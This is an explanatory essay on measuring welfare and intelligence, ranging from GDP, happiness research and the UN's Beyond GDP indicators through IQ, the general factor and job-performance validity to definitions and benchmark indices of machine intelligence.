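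Under the Treasury's manual, officials do not count all pounds equally, even after they have priced everything. They count future benefits for less than present ones, using a discount rate of 3.5% a year for most benefits over the first thirty years but 1.5% for effects on life and health. A £1 benefit that arrives in thirty years therefore counts as 36p if it is a shorter journey and 64p if it is better health. The Treasury reasons that people will probably be richer by then, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but an extra year of life will matter just as much.

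### What GDP includes

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" excludes goods that firms use up in making other goods, so that statisticians don't count a baker's flour twice. They mostly value services without a market price, such as state schooling, at what they cost to provide.

A parent who looks after a child at home adds nothing to GDP by doing so. If the parent takes a job and pays a neighbour to look after the child, GDP rises by the value of the parent's new work plus the neighbour's fee, although the child gets no more care than before. GDP also leaves out leisure and most of the value of free online services, and it doesn't reflect how a country's income is shared. Felling a forest adds the value of the timber to GDP, with no deduction for the loss of the forest. António Guterres, the UN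 Secretary-General, complained about this in remarks that the Daily Tribune published as *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026).

When Simon Kuznets presented the first official estimates of American national income to Congress in 1934, he warned that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, 2026). He also pointed out that economic welfare depends on how a country distributes its income, and that no income figure shows how hard or unpleasant the work was. His reservations about using national income as a proxy for welfare applied even before anyone had tried to manipulate the figure.

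GDP can grow for years while people's health stagnates or worsens. *Counting What Counts* (2026), written for the UN by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that median healthy life expectancy in Northern America stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the pandemic, while GDP per head grew strongly. British officials do not use GDP to choose between options for a project. The Treasury tells them that most projects are too small to affect GDP measurably, and that almost any public spending raises demand, even if what it buys is useless.

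### How far GDP is from welfare

To find out how much these omissions matter, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a broader measure in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagined someone about to live a whole life as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. France's welfare relative to America's, for example, is the factor λ by which one would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make that person indifferent between a random life there and a random life in France.

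In their model a year of life is worth ū + ln(consumption) + v(leisure), where ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive, and years after death are worth zero. In a simplified version without growth or discounting, if consumption is spread lognormally across the population, the average year is worth

u = ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2

where c is average consumption, ℓ is leisure and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption. The last term is a penalty for inequality, and it arises because an extra pound does less good to someone who already has many. A life lasts e years on average, so its expected value is e × u. Making the two lives equally attractive then gives

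ln λ = (u_France − u_US) + u_France × (e_France − e_US)/e_US

The first part compares an average year in each country, and the second adds the value of the extra years.

In 2005 French GDP per head was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per head was only 60%. But the French worked 535 hours a year per person against 877 in the United States, and they lived to about 80 instead of 77. They were also less unequal, with a σ of 0.42 against 0.54. The formula makes this difference in inequality worth ½(0.54² − 0.42²), or 0.058, which is the same as about 6% more consumption for everyone. Using detailed household surveys, Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92% of the American level. Their estimates for five of the 13 countries they studied in this way, with the United States at 100, were:

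| Country | GDP per head | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 75 | 97 |
| France | 67 | 92 |
| Russia | 37 | 21 |
| South Africa | 16 | 7 |
| China | 10 | 6 |

The correlation between welfare and GDP per head was 0.98, yet the median gap between the two in the 13 countries was about 35%. Both figures can be right because American GDP per head was more than 70 times Malawi's, and a gap of that size is small against such a range. GDP per head is therefore a good guide to whether Americans are better off than Malawians, but a poor guide to whether they are much better off than the French. Jones and Klenow also found that welfare grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1% a year against 2.1%, mainly because people were living longer.

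Mortality made the largest difference to the results, so they depend heavily on ū. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth about $6 million, then used the same ū for every country. The logarithm of consumption is much lower in a poor country, so a year of life there is worth much less in the model. At some level of consumption below 1% of America's, an extra year would count as a loss, which few people would accept. The measure also leaves out pollution, crime and political freedom. Still, it is hard to think of a plausible value for ū that would put France as far behind the United States as GDP does.

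### Whether richer people are happier

Jones and Klenow assumed that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. Researchers can test something close to this by surveying people about how they feel or how satisfied they are.

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin compared thirty surveys of happiness from nineteen countries. In every survey, people at the top of the income or status scale were happier on average than those at the bottom. But Americans had become much richer between 1946 and 1970 without becoming noticeably happier, and the differences in happiness between rich and poor countries looked small. Easterlin suggested that people judge their income against other people's, so raising everyone's income doesn't make them happier.

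Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that average life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of GDP per head, at about the same rate between countries as between people within one country. Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that faster growth had not brought faster gains in happiness in 37 countries followed for 12 to 34 years. The link between income and satisfaction across countries now seems fairly secure. The argument is mostly about change over time, which is difficult to settle because people may change what they mean by "very happy" over thirty years.

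In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton studied how income relates to people's ratings of their lives and, separately, to their daily emotions. They used more than 450,000 responses from a Gallup survey of 1,000 Americans a day. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income. The survey also asked whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, sadness or stress the day before. Those answers improved with income too, but only up to a household income of about $75,000 a year, which newspapers reported as the point at which money stops buying happiness.

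In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that people's average ratings of how they felt rose in step with the logarithm of their income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He had used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected about 1.7 million reports.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data, looking separately at happier and unhappier people, and found the plateau only among the unhappiest fifth or so, whose feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most other people, happiness kept rising with income, and in the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. The plateau had looked universal in the 2010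 study because most people had already given the most cheerful answers available, so the survey could record less misery but hardly any additional happiness.

The steady rise is also small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was only 0.09, and people on $250,000 scored about five points higher out of 100 than people on $15,000. These comparisons also don't prove that money caused the difference, since cheerful or healthy people may earn more. Lotteries give better evidence. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They reported in 2020 that large prizes had produced a lasting increase in life satisfaction, with a much smaller effect on happiness and mental health.

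These studies broadly support the assumption behind the £100 example, that a given percentage rise in income does about as much good for rich people as for poor people. They don't support adding up pounds regardless of who receives them.

### The case for money

Critics of GDP tend to overlook the advantages of money as a common unit. People who refuse to use a common unit still make trade-offs, but less consistently. A council that spends £5 million on a junction to prevent one death, and turns down a £1 million crossing that would have prevented another, has valued one life at £5 million or more and the other at less than £1 million. It would probably have noticed the inconsistency if it had written both figures down.

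Prices also carry information that nobody could collect by other means. In Friedrich Hayek's 1945 example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users all over the world economise without having to know what happened. Those who can most easily switch to something else do so first. A survey of life satisfaction could not produce that result. But, as described above, prices reflect what people can afford as well as what they want, and they leave out the harm from smoke that drifts over a neighbour who has no part in the sale.

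Money is also easy to observe. Statisticians can publish GDP every quarter, whereas several of the indicators that the UN's experts recommend arrive two to four years late. Over long periods, growth has paid for hospitals, schools and clean water, as those experts acknowledge. GDP per head may well be the best single number for judging roughly how well people live in an unfamiliar country.

### Other measures and what they omit

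The most direct alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The Treasury accepts a unit called the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Its 2021 guidance valued one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. The value is the same for everyone, so a project that raises a poor person's satisfaction by one point counts as much as one that does the same for a rich person.

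Life satisfaction has other weaknesses as a measure. Two people who are equally satisfied may give different scores. Most happiness surveys also record only ordered categories, and Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that changing the numbers assigned to those categories, while keeping their order, can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Amartya Sen has long argued that the very poor may learn to be content with little, so a government could conclude from their answers that they need nothing.

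Health services measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Researchers ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. If the answer is seven, a year with that condition counts as 0.7 of a QALY. A treatment that raises ten years from 0.7 to 0.8 counts as much as one that gives somebody an extra year in full health. QALYs let a health service compare hip replacements with cancer drugs, but they leave out everything except health. They also count a longer life for a disabled person as a smaller benefit than the same extension for someone without a disability. Partly for that reason, Congress in 2010 barred Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, from using such a measure as a threshold for coverage.

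Sen proposes looking at capabilities, the things that people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. Neither income nor satisfaction reliably captures that difference. Capabilities are hard to measure, however, because surveys mostly record what people do, not what they could have done, and because Sen deliberately gave no fixed list of capabilities or weights for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten, but she thinks that a gain on one cannot make up for falling below a minimum on another.

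### The search for a number beside GDP

The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, expresses part of this idea as a single figure. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. World output grew in 2025, so GDP alone would have given little sign of the slowdown.

In 2024, UN member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP, and Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an expert group in May 2025. A year later, the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, including deaths in conflict, healthy life expectancy, unpaid care work, loneliness, fine particles in city air and the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. Nearly half are already part of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The group also warns that some human rights violations, such as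 torture and forced disappearances, cannot sensibly be expressed as numbers.

If life expectancy rises in a country and loneliness gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether people there are better off overall. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges this and discusses several ways of choosing weights for a single index. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but those patterns do not show what people think is important. Equal weights are simple but arbitrary. Consulting experts or the public makes the judgements explicit, although the results depend on who is asked and how the question is put. Weights based on people's own preferences have the best justification, but nobody has estimated them yet for most of the indicators.

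After long discussion, the members could not agree on a headline number, but they described two possibilities. One starts from household disposable income per head and raises it for countries with less inequality than a fixed reference level, or lowers it for countries with more. The other makes the same adjustment, then subtracts more where health, the environment or some other part of life falls short of a benchmark. Like Jones and Klenow's approach, both start from money and correct it.

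Governments have not agreed either. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted a single index, according to a paper circulated to them in September 2026 after more than 160 submissions (United Nations, 2026). In November, Spain and Malaysia restarted the talks, which are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. People the experts consulted had warned that too complicated a framework could strengthen GDP as the default, and this seems the best argument for a headline number. But any such number depends on how much income makes up for a lost year of life, and governments would have to agree on that amount or let the statisticians choose it.

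## What IQ measures and what it leaves out

For more than a century, psychologists have measured intelligence using correlations, which could not settle the weights in an index of welfare. They give people a range of problems, observe that those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest, and treat whatever the problems have in common as the thing worth measuring.

### From raw marks to a score

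A typical IQ test has ten or so subtests, such as vocabulary, mental arithmetic, repeating strings of digits and completing visual patterns. The publisher first gives them to a sample that represents the population at each age. Suppose that a woman of 30 does better overall than 84% of people her age in the sample. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 84% of people fall below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so her position, z, is 1 and her score is

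IQ = 100 + 15z = 115

Someone who does better than 98% of their age group scores about 130.

IQ's mean of 100, its standard deviation of 15 and the spacing between its scores are all conventions. A person who moves from 100 to 115 overtakes 34% of the population, while one who moves from 115 to 130 overtakes only 14%. Both moves count as 15 points because psychologists fit the ranks to a bell curve. Nobody has shown that they are equal increases in intelligence, so IQ is an ordinal measure, even though its evenly spaced points make it look like an interval one.

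### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Since then, almost every pair of mental tests has shown a positive correlation. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts this pattern, called the positive manifold, among the most replicated findings in psychology.

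Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that each test draws on a general factor, g, and on something specific to that test. If λ is the correlation between a test and g (its loading), and g is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests correlate at 0.56 (the first with the second), 0.48 (the first with the third) and 0.42 (the second with the third). Then

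λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

so the first loading is 0.8, and the other two must be 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in that test's scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. With more tests, software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once. In real batteries g usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

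An IQ score adds up many subtests, so the parts specific to each subtest partly cancel out and the total is a fairly good estimate of g. Two people with the same IQ can still have very different strengths, because much of what each subtest measures is not g.

### Why a common factor may have no common cause

The correlations between scores on different mental tests have at least four possible explanations. One is that g is a power of the mind, and that people who have more of it are better at everything. The correlations alone do not show that this explanation is the right one.

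In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed a model in which test scores correlate without any general ability. For example, if the mind has 1,000 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and every test uses a random 500 of them, any two tests share about 250 processes, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis of these tests would still find a general factor, g, with loadings of about 0.7. Thomson's critics, chiefly Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings and that brain damage can impair one skill while sparing the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the evidence for these objections is solid. They add that a test of a single process seems impossible to build, so some overlap is inevitable.

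Han van der Maas and his collaborators have an explanation of their own, called mutualism, which they adapted from models of species that help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. In the model, each ability x grows at a speed a towards a limit K, with help from the other abilities:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

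M is the strength of the help that one ability gives another. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Take just vocabulary and reasoning, with M at 0.2 in both directions. A child whose limit for vocabulary is 10 units higher than another's will end up 10.4 units ahead in vocabulary and 2.1 units ahead in reasoning. If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable across the population, the final abilities still correlate at 0.38. When all the abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so no analysis of those correlations could tell the two apart.

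Gilles Gignac objected that g already looks stable at age three, whereas mutualism predicts that the correlations between abilities should grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his premise. A harder problem for mutualism is its prediction that training one ability should improve others, since experiments seldom find much improvement. Its defenders point out that the model needs only weak and scattered links between abilities.

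Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a more structured version of Thomson's idea. In their account, tests of all kinds draw on the same few executive processes, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and each kind also draws on processes of its own. Someone who loses track of a puzzle will fail it however good their spatial skills are, so weak executive processes limit performance on nearly everything. Unlike random sampling, the theory explains why some tests are more closely related to g than others.

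Van der Maas and colleagues contrast temperature with an economic index. When several thermometers rise and fall together, their common factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An index also summarises figures that move together, but it does not make companies prosper. Spearman thought g was like temperature. On the rival models it is more like an index, and a century of research has not produced an agreed account of what g would be if it were a cause. All the explanations could be partly right, but even though a single factor fits the scores, the scores alone offer little evidence that a single ability produces them.

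### Gould's objection and the meaning of validity

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this step the centre of his attack on intelligence testing, *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He called the error reification, treating an abstraction as a physical thing, and accused psychologists of calculating g and then looking for it in the brain. He added that the mathematics does not require a g. Louis Thurstone had shown in the 1930s that several separate abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, could account for the same correlations equally well.

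Jensen and other psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, replied that Thurstone's abilities also correlate with each other. A general factor therefore reappears one level up, and most researchers now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and narrower abilities beneath it. The choice of tests doesn't affect g much either. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the g factors from three different batteries taken by the same 436 adults and found that they correlated almost perfectly. Psychometricians also said that science uses many quantities that nobody can see or touch.

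These replies answer Gould's mathematical point well. Anyone who gives a broad set of tests will find much the same g, so it is not an accident of method. But Thomson's model also predicts that large sets of tests will agree, because each samples most of the mind. A stable factor need not be a thing in the head, as Gould argued, but he was wrong to suggest that this makes it arbitrary.

Whether IQ tests are valid depends on how a similar disagreement is resolved. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity in 1955 for attributes, such as intelligence or anxiety, that no single observation can define. They argued that such an attribute, or construct, gets its meaning from a network of theoretical claims about how it relates to other constructs and to observable things. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. For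 example, intelligence scores should rise during childhood and predict who learns quickly.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2004, under which a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. IQ tests do well by Cronbach and Meehl's standard because their scores relate to education, work and health much as one would expect. They are valid measures of g by Borsboom's standard only if differences in g cause differences in the scores. If mutualism is correct, IQ tests summarise many real abilities but do not measure a general one, though their scores predict equally well either way.

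### Job performance

Employers usually care about how well a test predicts job performance. For years they relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the correlation between ability tests and performance at 0.51. The correlation averaged 0.28 in the hundreds of US Employment Service studies behind that figure, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

Hunter first corrected the correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings for errors in measuring performance. Two supervisors often disagree about the same person. Hunter assumed that their ratings would correlate at 0.60, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. He then corrected for restriction of range. If a firm has hired only high scorers, its workers differ less in ability than the applicants did, so the correlation among workers understates how well the test would sort applicants.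 Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs and found that their scores varied about 1.5 times as much as scores within a single job. He used this ratio to raise the estimate by a further 42%, to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, rejected the second correction. Nobody had used the test to hire these workers, so their scores could have a narrow range only if employers had selected them on something closely related to it. To produce a restriction as large as Hunter's, the selection method would have had to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more, but interviews and other common methods correlate with ability at 0.50 at most. Without the correction, and with later European and British studies added, their estimate of validity is 0.31. They acknowledge that they had used and taught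 the older methods themselves.

Critics replied that Hunter had worked from the spread of scores that the studies reported, and that Sackett's group had set aside real data because of a theoretical argument. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, also complained that the new estimate ignores job complexity, since ability appears to matter more in demanding jobs. In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's method on a newer set of the same agency's studies, covering about 38,000 people, and estimated that applicants' scores varied only 6% more than workers'. A recent reanalysis of the older studies implies about 16%. Even a 16% difference would raise the estimate from 0.31 to only about 0.35, so Hunter's correction was probably much too large.

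Newer evidence is even less favourable. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. The critics still disagree, and six of them jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

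Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the employer gets the better worker 67% of the time when the correlation between the two is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31 and 57% when it is 0.22, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

All these estimates use supervisors' opinions as the measure of performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites US Army data in which general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings of soldiers' performance but at 0.65 with their proficiency at basic soldiering. Sackett and colleagues accept that ability may predict training results and technical skill better than it predicts ratings. A rating may reflect whether the supervisor likes someone. Proficiency tests, by contrast, favour people with high ability, because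 they partly resemble the ability test and don't measure whether a soldier is reliable day to day. The validity of the IQ score therefore depends on a second proxy, the measure of performance, which psychologists have studied much less.

### Whether ability stops mattering at the top

Intelligence predicts income more weakly than it predicts education. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of studies that followed people over time found an average correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income. The correlation could be different at the top of the scale.

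*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. The researchers suggest that family advantages and early luck, which lead to further success, decide who gets the very highest wages. The study covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

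A few weeks later the economist Marko Terviö tried the same analysis on Finnish conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a draft, reports a curve that closely resembles the Swedish one for the lower 90% of earners. But in Finland ability kept rising with earnings instead of levelling off, and it rose faster near the top. Among the best-paid 1%, 29% were in the highest of the test's nine categories. Terviö could not explain the difference, though he suggests that the two countries may divide wages from investment income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden did not try very hard on the test. His results are preliminary, but his data are at least as extensive as the Swedish data. Until someone explains the difference, the plateau should count as a finding about Sweden only.

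Even in Sweden, the plateau would not show that extra ability is useless, because Keuschnigg and colleagues studied how able the highest earners are, not how well the most able people do. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, has followed some of the most able for decades. It recruited children who had done exceptionally well by about age 13 on the SAT, a university admissions test meant for people several years older. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific papers, than those in the bottom quarter.

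The participants came from talent searches, so they may have had unusually ambitious families, and their early high scores may have brought them opportunities. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that ability makes no difference beyond some threshold. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists this idea among five persistent beliefs about such tests. The study is also compatible with the Swedish result. Very able people can do better on average than fairly able people even if most of the highest earners are only fairly able, because fairly able people are much more numerous and some of them are lucky.

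### What the tests leave out

Income depends on other traits too. The Finnish army also gives its conscripts a personality questionnaire of 218 yes-or-no items, covering traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Terviö found that later earnings rise with these scores in almost the same way as they do with cognitive scores. The two scores correlate at only 0.41, so an employer who knew a man's IQ would still know little about his personality scores.

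The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks that IQ tests also leave out a large part of good thinking. People taking a test know that each item has a right answer and that they should concentrate. Outside the test, they have to notice that a problem needs thought, question their first answer and fairly consider evidence against their own side. Stanovich calls this rationality and argues that people with high IQs can be bad at it.

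In one experiment, Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About three-quarters of the students thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher SAT scores were no less biased in favour of their own country.

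Other kinds of rational thinking overlap more with IQ. Correlations between intelligence and single tasks, such as using base rates or resisting a tempting wrong answer, are mostly modest, often between 0.2 and 0.4. But when Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many tasks into one long assessment, which they described in a 2016 book, the total correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. That is about as high as the correlation between some subtests of an ordinary IQ test. Single tasks are unreliable, and many participants were students, who differ less in ability than the general public. Both factors lower correlations. Stanovich's best evidence for a missing attribute is therefore bias towards one's own side. His broader claim, that IQ tests miss rationality in general, looks overstated.

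A doctor or teacher who stops using intelligence tests still has to judge people in some other way. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) argues that unstandardised judgement is more subjective and more prone to error, and recommends combining test scores with other information using rules fixed in advance.

### Raising the score

A person's IQ score can rise because they have become more intelligent, but it can also rise for other reasons, such as practice. People who take an ability test a second time gain about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points, according to a 2007 review by John Hausknecht and colleagues.

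Psychologists have tried to identify gains in g by looking at which subtests improve. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a rise of half a standard deviation in g would raise scores on the three tests by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 standard deviations, so scores would rise most on the tests most closely related to g. In 2007, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that practice did the reverse, raising scores most on the subtests with the lowest loadings. The method is crude, because it compares only a few subtests at a time and several different changes could produce the same pattern, but its result for practice agrees with common sense.

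Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which made some children stay on who would otherwise have left, so brighter children choosing more school can't fully explain the gain. However, in an earlier study of about 1,100 older Scots, Ritchie and others found that education was associated with better scores on particular subtests and not with higher general intelligence (g). Those narrower gains can still be valuable, since learning to reason with numbers is useful even if it doesn't improve vocabulary.

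Whole populations made the largest gains. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about three per decade, and that other industrial countries had seen similar or larger rises. The increase, now called the Flynn effect, had been hard to see because test publishers kept resetting the average to 100. Resetting seems to have had the same effect in the Finnish army, whose nine-point scale should average 5. While the boundaries between scores stayed fixed, the average rose from 5.05 to 5.87, which is equivalent to about six IQ points. Terviö reports that the army apparently moved the boundaries in 1996 and the average fell to 5.17, although raw scores kept rising.

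At a gain of three points per decade, an average person from a century ago would score about 70 on today's norms, near the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn thought it absurd to conclude that half of his grandparents' generation had been disabled. He noted that scores had risen most on abstract puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. He suggested that someone in 1900, if asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives credit for saying that both are mammals. Schools and modern jobs had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases.

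In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined data from several countries and concluded that a rise in the common factors behind the tests could not fully explain the gains in scores. Two people of equal underlying ability from different decades would score differently on some subtests, so comparing their IQs is partly like comparing lengths measured with different rulers. The gains still matter because abstract reasoning is real and useful, but they are not simply gains in g, and they can reverse. In Norway, scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell, even between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families were having children cannot explain the decline.

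The tests can still rank people of the same age who took them in the same year and under the same conditions. Applying a fixed threshold to scores from different years can lead to mistakes. Since 2002 the US Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, and an IQ of about 70 or below is an important part of the evidence for that disability. A defendant who takes a test with norms twenty years old may score about six points too high, and American courts disagree about whether to correct the score.

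## Whether machine intelligence is a single quantity

An IQ score gives a person's position among other people of the same age, so it has no meaning for a chess computer or a language model. To rank machines, researchers need either a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people or a set of tests that every machine can take, and they have tried both.

### A formula for intelligence in general

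Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should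 prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and hardly any elsewhere. A crude program that repeats whatever has earned reward before would score higher, because that works at least a little in many simple environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. No computer can calculate K in general either, so Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition, not a test.

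The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine a coin-guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 15. An agent that is perfect at the coin game and useless at chess scores 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03, across the two games, while an agent that is perfect at chess and useless at the coin game scores about 0.00003. A second machine has chess built in as a one-bit instruction and needs one extra bit to describe everything else. On that machine the coin player scores about 0.016 and the chess player scores 0.5, so the ranking is reversed.

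Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the ranking can be almost arbitrary. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI can score almost as low as possible. To show this, they put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to full reward for ever.

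Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, we have to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, although it welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. An environment that is simple to describe may not be one that anybody cares about. Universal intelligence, like an index of human development, is a single number only because someone has chosen the weights.

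### Learning quickly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and one reaches a certain standard at an unfamiliar game after 50 rounds while the other takes 50 million, the first is more intelligent.

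Legg and Hutter had deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. They wrote that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But their formula does reward learning quickly from experience, since a slow learner misses rewards. Chollet disagrees with them more deeply about scope. He thinks that intelligence can only be measured over some chosen range of tasks, and that for now the range should be tasks that matter to humans. His definition also gives each system one number, but a different range of tasks could produce a different ranking.

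Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to require only the knowledge people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle.

### One score from many benchmarks

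Most AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks in areas such as mathematics and programming. A benchmark is of little use once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers keep writing harder ones. As a result, models from 2023 and 2026 may have few tests in common. The research organisation Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to compare such models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the approach, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

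Epoch uses item-response theory, a method developed for school examinations. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Software searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

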